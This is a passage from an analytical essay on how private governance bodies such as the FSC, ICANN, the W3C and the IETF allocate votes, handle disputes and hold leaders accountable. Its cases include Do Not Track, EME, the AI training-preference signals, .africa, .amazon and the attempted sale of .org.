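The chambers also control changes to their own power, since amending the voting rules in the statutes takes the same majorities. The FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) includes a proposal for a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples, and another to change the voting percentages of individuals and organisations. Neither appears on the list of motions that passed. A fourth chamber with equal weight would cut each existing chamber's share of the vote from a third to a quarter, and a majority of each would have to approve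 the change. Indigenous groups currently sit in different chambers according to their purpose, with those that run forestry businesses alongside timber companies and those with social aims alongside trade unions.

### Two houses at ICANN

ICANN also groups voters by interest, but it gives civil society a weaker veto than the FSC does. Its Generic Names Supporting Organization, which develops policy for domains such as .com, has a council with two houses. The contracted house has seven votes: three for the registries that run the domains, three for the registrars that sell names in them, and one for an independent appointee. The non-contracted house has 13: six for commercial users of the internet, six for non-commercial users, and one for another appointee.

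Most decisions need a majority in both houses. A policy that imposes new contractual obligations on registries and registrars generally needs a supermajority, which can be reached in several ways under ICANN's bylaws.

| Route to a supermajority | Contracted votes needed (of 7) | Non-contracted votes needed (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of each house | 5 | 9 |
| Three quarters of the contracted house and a majority of the other | 6 | 7 |
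| Majority of the contracted house and three quarters of the other | 4 | 10 |

Any four contracted votes can block a policy, so the registries and registrars can always stop one together. The registries can't do so alone. If all three of their councillors vote against a policy, it still passes if the other four contracted votes and ten of the 13 votes in the other house support it. Non-commercial users can't block a policy alone either. If they cast their six votes against it, the other seven votes in their house are still a majority, and the policy passes if all seven and six of the seven contracted votes support it. To block it, non-commercial users need one more vote against it in their own house or two in the contracted house.

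The arrangement gives the surest veto to the companies bound by the policies. They promise by contract to follow future policies, which would be reckless if other groups could simply outvote them. A supermajority in the council also limits ICANN's board, which can then reject the policy only if more than two thirds of the directors find it contrary to the interests of ICANN or its community. If the policy has less support in the council, a simple majority of directors can make that finding.

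### Objections and votes at the W3C

At the W3C, working groups seek consensus, but the chair can proceed despite dissent. A dissenter may then file a formal objection with reasons, and someone above the group must rule on it before the specification advances. Until 2023, the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, or staff acting for him made these rulings. Since then, a council made up mostly of people elected by the members has made them.

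The members can overturn such a decision. Each member organisation has one representative on the W3C's advisory committee. If 5% of the representatives support an appeal, the W3C holds a ballot in which each member has one vote and a majority of the votes cast decides. A large browser company has the same vote as a small charity, but there are many more companies than charities. Two disputes between commercial and civil-society interests tested this process within a few years of each other, and only one ended in a standard that companies used.

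### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a line that a browser could add to every request it sent, telling websites that the user did not want to be tracked. The W3C set up a working group in 2011 to define it. By the end of 2012 every major browser could send the signal, but the group still had to decide what a company receiving it should do. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people's browsing across different sites. Advertisers were willing to stop using this data to target ads, but wanted to keep collecting much of it for other purposes.

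Prospects looked fairly good in February 2012, when the Digital Advertising Alliance, a US industry body, promised at a White House event that its members would honour a browser-based signal. A few months later Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would turn on Do Not Track by default. Advertisers objected that a default setting does not express a user's choice. The group therefore had to decide both what the signal required and whose choice it represented.

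In July 2013 the chairs rejected the advertising industry's text as the basis for further work, and the Digital Advertising Alliance left the group two months later. The group published candidate specifications in 2015 and 2016, but few companies followed them. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the signal and there was no sign that more planned to. The group's rules let it decide without the advertisers' agreement, but the standard needed their cooperation to work.

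### Copy protection in browsers

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is an interface that lets a web page play copy-protected video through a decryption module in the browser. Video services wanted it to stop relying on plug-ins such as Silverlight. The specification's editors came from Google, Microsoft and Netflix. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which joined the W3C in 2013 largely to oppose the project, objected that US law can punish people for bypassing copy protection even when their purpose is lawful. A researcher looking for security flaws or a developer making video accessible to blind people could therefore face a lawsuit.

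The EFF eventually offered to stop opposing EME if W3C members promised not to use those laws against people who bypassed the protection for legitimate reasons. The members never agreed to this. Berners-Lee argued that browser companies would build the feature with or without the W3C, and that people were better off if they did so there. In July 2017 he overruled the objections, and the EFF gathered enough support to force a vote of the members.

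Of the 185 members that voted, 108 supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained, so support was 65.5% excluding abstentions. The W3C published EME as a standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day. Under a rule like the FSC's, which requires two thirds overall, the same count would have fallen two votes short. The gap might well have been larger under chamber voting, since the non-profits would have had a fixed share of the vote instead of being a small minority.

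The W3C's vote to publish Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) produced a decision, and the organization survived it. The vote was a weaker test of the W3C's power over its strongest members, because all the major browsers already included EME. A vote against publication would have withheld the W3C's endorsement but would not have removed EME from browsers.

### AI Preferences

The IETF's AI Preferences group has tried several times to narrow the question it has to decide. After the last call of September 2025 failed, its editors proposed purpose-based categories, including one for search, which the IETF describes as output that links to its source and represents it only through verbatim excerpts. This would have let a publisher refuse training and summaries and still appear in search results. The proposal did not have consensus when the editors made it and did not gain it afterward.

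By March 2026 the group had gone back to a smaller core. Mark Nottingham, who ran the session, reported in the IETF's minutes (2026) that it had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary, and that it made progress at its interim meetings but little between them. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) show participants starting again from examples of how people use content, which they sorted into training, use and presentation. Some wanted the signals to allow for private agreements, so that a licence between a publisher and an AI company would override a general refusal.

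The August version of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) carries a warning that nothing in it reflects the group's consensus. Working drafts expire unless their editors renew them, and this one will lapse on 20 February 2027. The companion draft, on attaching preferences to web content, had already expired by July, according to the IETF. Kelley, who wrote the four AI companies' training signal, explained that the group had set aside its robots.txt proposal to concentrate on the vocabulary.

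Kelley's draft borrows the group's definition of training, which covers using content to change a generative model's learned parameters and exempts models that only classify or rank things. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*, a site that does nothing expresses no preference, and this describes every robots.txt file now on the web. AI companies can therefore keep treating the lack of a stated preference as no obstacle to training.

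Companies can respond to the same signal in different ways. Google plans to treat a training refusal as if the site had also blocked Google-Extended, Google's own control, unless the site has set that control separately. Google-Extended also governs whether the Gemini app may use a page to answer questions. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that a site wanting only to stop training could therefore lose its citations in Gemini. Microsoft has a separate preference for AI answers, which site owners can set page by page. OpenAI's description of the training it will stop, "foundational generative AI training", sounds narrower than Kelley's definition. Meta has welcomed the signal but has not promised to obey it.

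Google maintains that the early adoption helps the IETF process. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* reproduces a company statement that site owners benefit now from the group's definition of training, while discussions continue on the rest of the vocabulary. This is true, but if those discussions fail, the signal will cover training and leave AI answers to each company's own controls.

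### Who gains if nothing happens

Do Not Track and EME went through the same organisation under largely the same process, so the decision rule can't explain why companies adopted only one of them. The more important difference was who had to do the work. The browser makers and video services that wanted EME could build it themselves. Browser makers could also easily send the Do Not Track signal, but they relied on advertising companies to obey it, and those companies would have lost valuable data by doing so.

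This qualifies the IETF's faith in working implementations. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the internet's protocols defeated Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival set developed by formal standards bodies in the 1980s with the backing of governments and large manufacturers. The IETF's engineers tested and revised working code, while the OSI committees tried to finish complete specifications first, and reconciling so many interests made the texts enormously complex. By the early 1990s, many committee members were coordinating their work by email over the protocols they meant to replace. Working code settled that contest because every user gained from a network that functioned. It can't settle a dispute over a rule that burdens one side and benefits the other, unless the burdened side implements the rule.

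The outcome if no decision is made matters as much, because it determines what each side can get by waiting. Without a Do Not Track standard, companies would go on tracking people, so advertisers had little reason to compromise. In the EME dispute, browsers would go on playing protected video even without a W3C standard, so the EFF gained nothing from delay. A state can change what each side gains by waiting. California now requires businesses to treat a similar browser signal, Global Privacy Control, as a valid request not to sell or share a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it, among other things, of ignoring such requests.

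In the AI Preferences group, the gains from delay depend on the topic. AI developers have reasons to want a common signal for training, but much less reason to want one for AI answers, because they can keep setting the terms themselves while the group argues. Digital-rights groups also prefer no broad signal to a restrictive one, so the deadlock there is not just one industry stalling, which is what critics accused advertisers of doing with Do Not Track. The four companies' announcement has made waiting easier for AI developers. Publishers can no longer withhold agreement on training until they win concessions on answers, although Resnick's guidance would have ruled out that bargain anyway.

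A narrow question is easier to settle, but someone has to choose what to leave out. The W3C's members voted yes or no on a finished text, while the Do Not Track group had to agree on what tracking was, what a default setting meant and what data a company could keep. The AI Preferences group came close to agreement on training by leaving out the uses that publishers now care about most. That choice is hard to call neutral, though the group may not have meant to favour one side. These three disputes can't show how much a narrow question helps by itself, because in each of them fewer powerful parties also had something to lose on the narrower question.

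The FSC faces a milder version of the same problem. When a chamber blocks a motion there, the existing forestry standard stays in force, so members who wanted something stricter still have the old rules to rely on. If a new body adopts the FSC's thresholds before it has written any standards, a group that wants none at all can get its way with only half the votes in one chamber. The founders can reduce that advantage by writing the first standard themselves, or by providing that a default standard takes effect if the chambers miss a deadline.

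## Who can overrule or remove the people in charge?

Members who lose a dispute are more likely to accept the result if they have some power over the people who handled it. A private body can let anyone harmed by a decision request a review, let members remove leaders before their terms end, or let members veto the budget and changes to the body's basic rules. A review can correct a decision but leaves the people who made it in office, and removing them punishes them without reversing the decision. A veto can stop a change before it takes effect, but only on the subjects it covers.

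ICANN has had reviews since its early years and added the other two mechanisms in 2016, when US government supervision ended. The IETF relies less on these three mechanisms and more on an unusual way of choosing its leaders.

### The Empowered Community

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) make the organisation accountable to "the community", but a community can't sue anyone unless it has a legal form. ICANN's therefore has one, a non-profit association under California law called the Empowered Community. It has no staff, property or directors. Its five members, known as decisional participants, represent the regional internet registries, the operators of country-code domains, the council that makes policy for generic domains such as .com, individual internet users, and governments. The bylaws give the association these powers over ICANN's board,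 which has 16 voting directors:

| Power | Who can start the process | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws or a sale of ICANN's assets | The board, by proposing it | Three participants, with no more than one objecting |
| Reject a change to the ordinary bylaws | One participant, with one supporter | Three participants, with no more than one objecting |
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | One participant, with one supporter | Four participants |
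| Remove one of the eight directors picked by ICANN's Nominating Committee | One participant, with one supporter | Three participants, with no more than one objecting |
| Remove one of the seven directors picked by a single participant | That participant | Three quarters of that participant's own vote |
| Recall every director except the president | One participant, with two supporters | Four participants |

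To reject ICANN's budget, for example, an individual first asks one participant to object. The participant has 21 days from ICANN's notice to take up the petition and seven more to find another participant to support it. ICANN then holds a public forum within 21 days, and the participants have another 21 to decide. The whole process takes about ten weeks. If the board ignores a rejection, the community can go to mediation, then to an independent panel, and if necessary to court. Meanwhile, ICANN runs on a caretaker budget.

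Removing a director is simpler to enforce because every director except the president signs a letter of resignation before taking office. The letter takes effect automatically once the community has completed the removal procedure, so a director cannot block removal by refusing to resign.

The bylaws count a participant that misses the deadline as abstaining. Abstentions can stop the board from changing a fundamental bylaw, because three participants must agree to the change. They help the board adopt a budget, because it can do so unless four participants object, and two participants that fail to reply therefore protect a budget as well as two that vote for it.

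Governments advise the board and can also vote on whether to overturn its actions. They lose that vote when the board acts on the consensus advice of the Governmental Advisory Committee. A rejection that normally needs the support of four of the five participants then needs three of the remaining four. Without this rule, governments could ask for a decision and then help protect it from challenge.

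The community has used its power to approve changes several times. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) covers the first forum, held in June 2017 on a plan to move complaints against ICANN to a new board committee, which now exists. ICANN held another approval forum on 11 June 2026. The community has used its powers to reject and remove much less, and it has never dismissed a director or recalled the board.

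A recent attempt to use the rejection power failed at the first stage. ICANN's bylaws require regular outside reviews of its performance, including one of its accountability and transparency at least every five years. The last accountability review reported in May 2020, and the board then postponed the next one. On 3 May 2026 the board approved a bylaw that formally pauses the reviews while ICANN considers redesigning them. The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents individual users, petitioned to have the bylaw rejected. According to ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, more than nine years after the last. This worst case assumes that the pause runs its full 24 months and that no new system replaces the old one.

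ALAC's chair, Jonathan Zuck, asked the other four participants for support on 1 June. In *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*, Zuck (2026) argued that it might be better for ICANN to remain in breach of its bylaws than to rewrite them to excuse the delay. According to the Empowered Community Administration (2026), no other participant backed the petition within the seven days, so it never reached a forum or a vote. ALAC had also asked the community to challenge the postponement in June 2025. ALAC says the other participants dismissed that petition without explanation.

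The other groups may have thought a pause was sensible while the redesign continues, but the procedure also favoured the board. The Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) explains that the regional internet registries asked their communities whether to support ALAC, received no messages in favour, and so declined. Few engineers who manage IP addresses are likely to study an ICANN bylaw within a week. Requiring several groups to act together protects the board from one angry faction, but it leaves that faction with no remedy when the others are indifferent.

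### Reconsideration and independent review

Individuals and companies have two ways to challenge ICANN without the community's help. The cheaper is a reconsideration request, which anyone materially affected by an action of the board or staff may file, normally within 30 days. The requester must show that ICANN contradicted its mission or policies, ignored important information, or relied on false information. ICANN's ombudsman, who handles complaints of unfair treatment, evaluates most requests, and a board committee then recommends an answer to the full board. ICANN pays the ordinary costs. However, the board is judging itself or its staff, and most requests fail.

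The Independent Review Process (IRP) sends disputes with ICANN to an outside panel. Any person, company or group may bring a case if ICANN's alleged breach of its articles or bylaws has directly harmed them. The process does not cover disputes about IP addresses, protocol parameters or the assignment of country-code domains. Each side picks one of the three panelists, and those two pick the third. The panel examines the facts afresh and aims to decide within six months. ICANN pays for the panel, but claimants usually pay their own lawyers.

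A panel that hears a claim against ICANN has narrower powers than a court. Its ruling on whether ICANN broke the bylaws is final and binding, subject to an appeal to a larger panel. The board must respond in public, and if it rejects the ruling, the claimant can ask a court to enforce it. But the panel can only recommend a remedy, so a claimant who wins still depends on ICANN to provide one. The panel also may not replace the board's reasonable business judgment with its own.

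### The .africa dispute

The dispute over .africa shows how a challenge to an ICANN board decision can proceed. In 2012 ICANN invited applications for new top-level domains. DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA) and ZA Central Registry (ZACR), a South African non-profit backed by the African Union, both applied for .africa. Because .africa is a geographic name, the winner needed the support of most African governments. In April 2013 the Governmental Advisory Committee advised ICANN to reject DCA's application, and the board did so in June. DCA filed a reconsideration request, which failed.

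DCA gave notice of an independent review in October 2013, according to Domaining Africa, a site that favours its case. In May 2014 the panel told ICANN to stop processing ZACR's application until it had ruled. Lawyers disagreed about whether the rules then in force made a panel's ruling binding on ICANN. DCA argued that the ruling must be binding because ICANN had made applicants give up the right to sue, which left the review as their only forum. The panel agreed that its ruling would be binding.

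The panel gave its decision on 9 July 2015, in the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015). ICANN's *Independent Review Panel Finds in Favor of DCA Trust* (2015) summarises the reasoning. The governments' committee had given no reasons for its advice, ICANN had not asked for any, and the board had acted without checking how the committee reached its view. The panel unanimously found that ICANN had broken its rules. It recommended that ICANN resume evaluating DCA's application and keep .africa out of the root zone in the meantime. The board agreed a week later.

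The review had taken 21 months, and ICANN had to pay for it. *ICANN Accountability Deficits Revealed in .AFRICA Panel Ruling*, from NCUC, ICANN's group for non-commercial users, puts the bill at more than $400,000, while Domain Incite's *New gTLD program thrown into chaos as ICANN loses .africa case* puts it at more than $600,000. Neither figure includes DCA's legal fees, which DCA had to pay itself.

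DCA's application then failed because the evaluators found that it lacked enough support from African governments. DCA sued in California in 2016. A federal judge temporarily stopped ICANN from awarding the domain, but the case moved to a state court, which refused to extend the block, and ICANN gave .africa to ZACR in February 2017. In 2019 the state court ended the lawsuit without deciding whether ICANN had treated DCA fairly. It relied on judicial estoppel, the rule that a party can't win one case by asserting something and then assert the opposite in another. DCA had persuaded the review panel that it could not sue, so the court barred the lawsuit. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2021, about eight years after DCA first asked for the review.

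Even a fair evaluation might have rejected DCA in 2013, because its rival had far more government support. The review made ICANN follow its own procedure, but it could not give DCA the endorsements it lacked. The litigation also revealed a flaw in the design, since DCA won a binding review by arguing that it could not sue, and was later barred from suing because it had made that argument.

### What winning a review changes

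Sophia Bekele, who founded DCA, argues that the .africa case is typical. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she writes that claimants have filed more than a dozen reviews since 2012, that a case can cost millions of dollars in legal fees, and that even claimants who win rarely get a meaningful remedy. She has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the best-known rulings against ICANN partly support it.

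| Dispute | What the panel found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| .xxx, a domain for pornography | 2010: ICANN wrongly went back on its finding that the application qualified | ICANN approved .xxx in 2011 |
| .africa | 2015: ICANN acted on governments' advice without asking for reasons | ICANN resumed the evaluation, DCA failed it and its rival won |
| .inc, .llc and .llp | 2016: the board did not properly examine a challenge to the applicant's evaluation | The applicant did not get the domains |
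| .amazon | 2017: ICANN rejected Amazon's application without adequate reasons of its own | Amazon got the domain after long talks with South American governments |
| .web | 2021: ICANN left a complaint about the auction undecided | The board considered the complaint and rejected it in 2023 |
| Price caps in .org and .info | 2022: ICANN did not decide openly, and left a board decision to staff | The contracts stayed the same |

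Two of the six claimants eventually got what they wanted. The success rate for all claimants is lower, because ICANN has also won cases outright, including one that Booking.com brought over .hotels. The panel in the .xxx case said its ruling was not binding, but the ruling still changed the result because the error had decided the matter. Once ICANN had to accept that the application qualified, it had little ground left for refusing it. In the .africa and .web cases, correcting the error still left ICANN free to decide either way.

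Until 2019, ICANN's contracts limited how much the registries for .org and .info could charge. ICANN renewed the contracts without those limits, and in February 2020 Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, sought an independent review. The panel ruled in December 2022 that ICANN had not made the decision openly and that the choice was a policy matter for the board, but it rejected the claim of discrimination. It described the breaches as procedural and suggested that ICANN hire an economist and consult widely on whether price limits served the public.

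ICANN refunded the costs the panel had awarded and hired the economist. In November 2024 the board decided not to change the contracts. ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) gives several reasons. In the four years after the limits ended, the wholesale price of .org had not risen, and the price of .info had risen no more than the old limit would have allowed. Both domains were losing customers to newer ones. ICANN also noted that the panel had disclaimed any power to order a remedy and any expertise in ICANN's internal operations. On this view, a review exists to ensure that the board decides properly, and the board may then reach the same result.

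That is a reasonable defence of the principle, but the new process was weaker than the open one, drawing in diverse stakeholders, that the panel had suggested. ICANN chose the economist, invited Namecheap to respond to the findings, and went back to the public comments of 2019. Namecheap also objected that the registries might be holding prices down only until the case ended. The economist replied that growing competition made large price rises less likely. The price data can't settle this, because they all come from years in which the registries knew that a panel or ICANN was still considering the limits.

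The case took four years and nine months from filing to the board's final answer. A late ruling may still be useful to a business with a continuing interest in prices, but a group trying to stop a single transaction would need a faster mechanism, as the attempted sale of .org showed.

### Who stopped the sale of .org?

In November 2019 the Internet Society, the non-profit that supports the IETF, agreed to sell Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, to the private equity firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. Non-profits around the world use .org addresses and can't easily change them. Many feared that an owner seeking a return would raise prices or give in more readily to demands to suspend their sites. Hundreds of organisations signed letters against the sale, and protesters gathered outside ICANN's offices in Los Angeles. Ethos offered to limit price rises for several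 years and set up a stewardship council, but this did not satisfy critics.

ICANN could block the deal because its contract with the registry required ICANN's consent to a change of control, though ICANN could not unreasonably withhold it. The Empowered Community had no vote, since its powers cover ICANN's own assets, budgets and bylaws but not consent under a contract. An independent review could not have settled the matter in time either. The board considered the sale for about five months. Namecheap filed for a review during that period, and the ruling took almost three years.

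On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse consent to the Internet Society's sale of the .org registry. His office supervises charities in the state, including ICANN, and he warned that it would take whatever action was necessary to protect non-profits. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April. It objected that the sale would turn a registry with a public mission into one that had to serve investors and would leave it with $360 million of debt, and that the proposed stewardship council was untested and might not be independent. The Internet Society complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator, which it was never meant to be.

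Without the contract, ICANN would have had no decision for the protesters or the attorney general to influence. But the contract did not determine what ICANN would decide. In 2019 ICANN received more than 3,000 public comments on removing price limits from the .org contract, almost all hostile, and removed the limits anyway. It had a contractual say and faced strong protest in both disputes, but the attorney general, who supervises it as a charity, intervened only in 2020. This suggests that the attorney general's letter mattered a good deal. It is not proof, because a sale to private equity was a more drastic change than lifting a price limit, and the board might have refused without the letter.

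Protest probably worked mainly by drawing in people with power over ICANN, including members of the US Congress and the attorney general. The refusal also strengthened ICANN's later case against price limits, because its economist relied partly on the fact that a non-profit still ran .org and had promised not to raise prices much.

### Random selection and recall at the IETF

The IETF has no outside panel and no association of members that can veto its budget. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, the engineer David Clark told a meeting in 1992, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting". Instead of holding elections, the IETF draws lots to form the group that chooses who approves standards and hears appeals.

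Each year the president of the Internet Society appoints a non-voting chair of the nominating committee, who calls for volunteers. People qualify by attending IETF meetings regularly, or through other recent work such as leading a working group. A public formula picks ten volunteers using future random numbers, such as lottery results, that the chair announces in advance. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check the selection. The ten collect comments on the candidates, interview them and fill about half the leadership posts, most of which have two-year terms. Another body must confirm their choices. The Internet Architecture Board confirms those for the Internet Engineering Steering Group, and the Internet Society's trustees confirm those for the architecture board.

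No more than two of the ten may have the same main employer. Without this limit, a company that supplied 30% of a large pool of volunteers would expect to get three of the ten seats in a simple lottery and would have about a 5% chance of holding a majority. Candidates also can't campaign for votes in the usual sense, because they don't know who will choose them until the draw.

The IETF can also remove leaders early. Twenty people who qualify for the Nominating Committee may petition for a recall. No more than two may share an employer, so a petition needs support from at least ten employers or independent participants. The president of the Internet Society then appoints the chair of a recall committee, and its members are chosen by a new draw under much the same rules. Neither the petitioners nor the accused leader may serve on the committee. Removal takes three quarters of the votes cast,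 or eight if all ten members vote, so two members who share the leader's employer can't block it alone.

The IETF has used the random draw every year for decades. Recall has hardly been used, and no leader appears to have lost office through it. Participants seldom need it, because within two years they can tell the next committee why a leader should not continue. To replace leaders, ICANN's community would have to persuade several organisations to act together within weeks, whereas the IETF's regular selection process allows replacement without anyone having to organise it. The IETF also needs no separate veto over its constitution, because participants adopt its procedural rules by rough consensus, much as they adopt technical standards.

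Bucknall and colleagues contrast these arrangements with those for the protocols that connect AI agents to other software, where a few people and companies hold most of the power. They add that observers dispute how open the IETF is in practice. The randomly drawn Nominating Committee deliberates in private and doesn't publish its reasons for dropping a leader, so participants may never learn which of the leader's decisions led it to do so.

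## What happens when governments or courts push against a private body?

California's attorney general could pressure ICANN over .org because ICANN is a charity under California law. Every private body has a home state with some similar legal power over it, and a global body also faces governments that have no such power but object to its decisions. ICANN worked under US supervision for 18 years before it became independent. AFRINIC, Africa's IP address registry, got into a dispute with one of its members and went about three years without a board.

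### The 1998 settlement

ICANN grew out of a US government plan to stop running the domain name system. In June 1998 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation to take over. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) gave the corporation four tasks: allocating blocks of IP addresses to the regional registries, overseeing the root servers, deciding when to add top-level domains, and coordinating the assignment of other technical parameters. NTIA wanted a single body in charge because each task depends on everyone using the same list. The agency called these tasks "narrow issues" and denied that it was proposing a system of internet governance.

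NTIA narrowed the mandate after receiving more than 650 comments on a draft. The draft gave the corporation the job of coordinating the development of technical parameters. Commenters pointed out that some of this was the IETF's work, so NTIA changed "development" to "assignment". Others wanted the founding principles to cover human rights and free speech, and NTIA replied that existing law already protected them.

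Deciding which top-level domains to add, one of the four tasks, was never purely technical. Whoever does it also decides which companies may sell names in those domains, and sometimes who may use a name that several parties want. Most of ICANN's conflicts with governments have come from this task.

NTIA's policy kept governments and intergovernmental organisations out of the management of names and addresses. Officials could advise the new corporation but not vote on its board, although each government kept authority over its own country-code domain. Some commenters complained that a US headquarters would impose US law on the internet, and NTIA answered that the corporation had to be based somewhere. NTIA also declined to exempt the corporation from antitrust law, because it expected lawsuits to help keep the corporation accountable.

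### Why the United States stayed, and why it left

NTIA set September 2000 as the latest date for the handover, but it kept a supervisory contract for another 16 years. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Milton Mueller, a scholar who took part in these disputes, blames ICANN's early conduct. He says a small group had picked ICANN's first board partly in secret, and the Commerce Department wanted members to have some say in choosing later ones. ICANN delayed, then let internet users elect a few directors, who included critics such as Karl Auerbach and Andy Müller-Maguhn. The other directors isolated these critics, and ICANN abolished the elections. US officials concluded that they could not yet give up oversight.

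NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) describes the government's everyday role as "limited and clerical". When someone requested a change to the root zone file, NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its procedures and then authorised Verisign, which maintains the file, to make the change. NTIA's leverage came from choosing the contractor. In March 2012 it rejected every bid for the next contract, including ICANN's, and awarded the work to ICANN only in July, after a second round. In a separate 2009 agreement, ICANN had accepted regular outside reviews of its performance.

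The arrangement annoyed other governments, which saw the US promoting private governance while keeping a special position for itself. They pressed this point hard at a December 2012 conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance made the US position harder to defend, although Mueller accepts that the surveillance had nothing to do with ICANN. ICANN's own group for non-commercial users, NCSG (2014), argued that giving one government exclusive power over a global resource had encouraged division and fragmentation.

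The US decision to give up control of ICANN for good is still odd, because political scientists usually model delegation as a contract in which a government hires an expert body and can always take the job back. Raustiala (2023), in *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet*, argues that the US gave up that option deliberately, to keep the internet away from organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union, where authoritarian governments were seeking more control. Becker (2019), in *When public principals give up control over private agents*, argues that governments give up control when there is strong outside pressure on the contract and little risk that the independent body would depart far from existing policy. Reforms inside ICANN met the second condition.

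The terms of the handover fit both explanations. When NTIA announced its plan in March 2014, it ruled out any replacement led by governments. The proposal needed broad community support and had to strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, satisfy the organisations that used ICANN's services, and keep the internet open. NTIA kept its leverage during the talks because it could extend the contract, which it did for a year when the work ran late. Participants held more than 600 meetings and calls and exchanged some 33,000 messages.

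Their plan replaced the government contract with direct agreements between ICANN and the organisations that depend on its lists: the domain operators, the regional address registries and the IETF. The agreements set service standards, and the customers can move the work to another operator if ICANN performs badly. ICANN also had to accept the Empowered Community's powers over its board and write the outside reviews into its bylaws. According to NTIA (2016), a panel of governance experts judged the chance of a takeover by governments or companies to be "extremely remote".

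Congress had never assigned the supervision of ICANN to any agency, so the government could end that supervision by letting the contract lapse. Four states sued to stop this, arguing that the handover needed congressional approval (Fierce Network, *ICANN takes control of internet naming as federal judge denies injunction request*). A federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

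After the US left, it could no longer enforce its conditions on ICANN. In May 2026, ICANN's board formally paused the reviews that ICANN had first promised the US government in 2009. NTIA could once have raised the matter when the contract came up for renewal. Now ICANN's community is responsible for doing so, and only one of its five groups objected to the pause.

### How governments take part without ruling

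Governments have their own body inside ICANN, the Governmental Advisory Committee. More than 180 governments belong to it, and it has a non-voting seat on the board. The committee can advise on any matter of public policy, and the board must consider its advice.

Governments' advice to ICANN has special force when their committee adopts it by consensus, which the bylaws define as general agreement without any formal objection. Rejecting such advice takes at least 60% of the board, or ten of its 16 voting directors, one more than an ordinary majority. The board must then negotiate in good faith for a solution that both sides can accept. If they find none, the board may go ahead after giving its reasons. Rejecting a policy backed by a supermajority of the council for generic domains takes 11 votes, one more than rejecting the governments' consensus advice.

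The 2016 reforms introduced both the 60% rule and the fixed definition of consensus. Without that definition, the committee could have switched to majority voting and presented the majority's view as advice that the board could reject only if ten directors voted against it. Now a single government can deprive advice of its special force by objecting. This protects ICANN from a large bloc of states, but it also lets one powerful state protect a company or an ally.

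### The .amazon dispute

In 2012 Amazon applied for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. Brazil and Peru objected on behalf of the countries of the Amazon basin, which did not want a company to have exclusive control of their region's name. ICANN's rules for the application round required government support for certain kinds of geographic names, which included "Africa" but not "Amazon". Brazil and Peru therefore had to rely on the advisory committee.

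The committee failed to reach consensus in April 2013 because the United States objected. In July the US announced that it would remain neutral. No other government objected, and the committee advised ICANN to reject the applications. The board did so in May 2014.

Amazon asked for an independent review, and in July 2017 the panel ruled two to one in its favour. The governments had given no reasons for their advice, and ICANN's board had not checked for itself whether there was a sound public-policy reason. The board had failed in much the same way in the .africa case. The panel told ICANN to evaluate the applications again. Since 2016, ICANN's bylaws have required advisory committees to explain their advice.

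ICANN then encouraged the company and the eight countries to negotiate. Amazon offered e-readers and web hosting worth millions of dollars, while the countries wanted a share in running the domain. By May 2019, when the board let the applications proceed, the committee was asking ICANN to help the two sides reach a settlement, so the board did not have to reject the committee's latest advice outright. Colombia challenged the decision without success, and .amazon entered the root zone in 2020. Amazon promised to keep culturally sensitive names out of use and to let each country use an address in the domain for its own purposes.

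The governments delayed the company for about seven years and won modest concessions. Their advice had influence only because the US chose not to object, and it eventually failed because nobody had recorded the reasons for it. A government that wants lasting influence over such a body does better to have its interests written into the rules beforehand, as governments had done for names such as .africa.

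### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru. He also asked it to help cancel the security certificates of websites in those domains and to shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March.

Marby refused partly because ICANN could not have done everything Fedorov wanted. Independent organisations run most of the root servers, and other companies issue the certificates. ICANN could have begun removing .ru from the root zone, but Marby argued that this was outside its mandate. Its mission does not include punishing countries or restricting access to parts of the internet, and no agreed policy lets it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. He added that doing so would permanently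 damage trust in the system, and that people need internet access to get reliable information in a war.

ICANN's narrow 1998 mandate let it refuse Ukraine's 2022 request to revoke Russia's top-level domains without taking a position on the war. Had it agreed, every government with a powerful enemy would have had a reason to build its own DNS root. But the mandate rules out sanctions however good the cause, and the refusal is unlikely to have looked neutral to Ukrainians.

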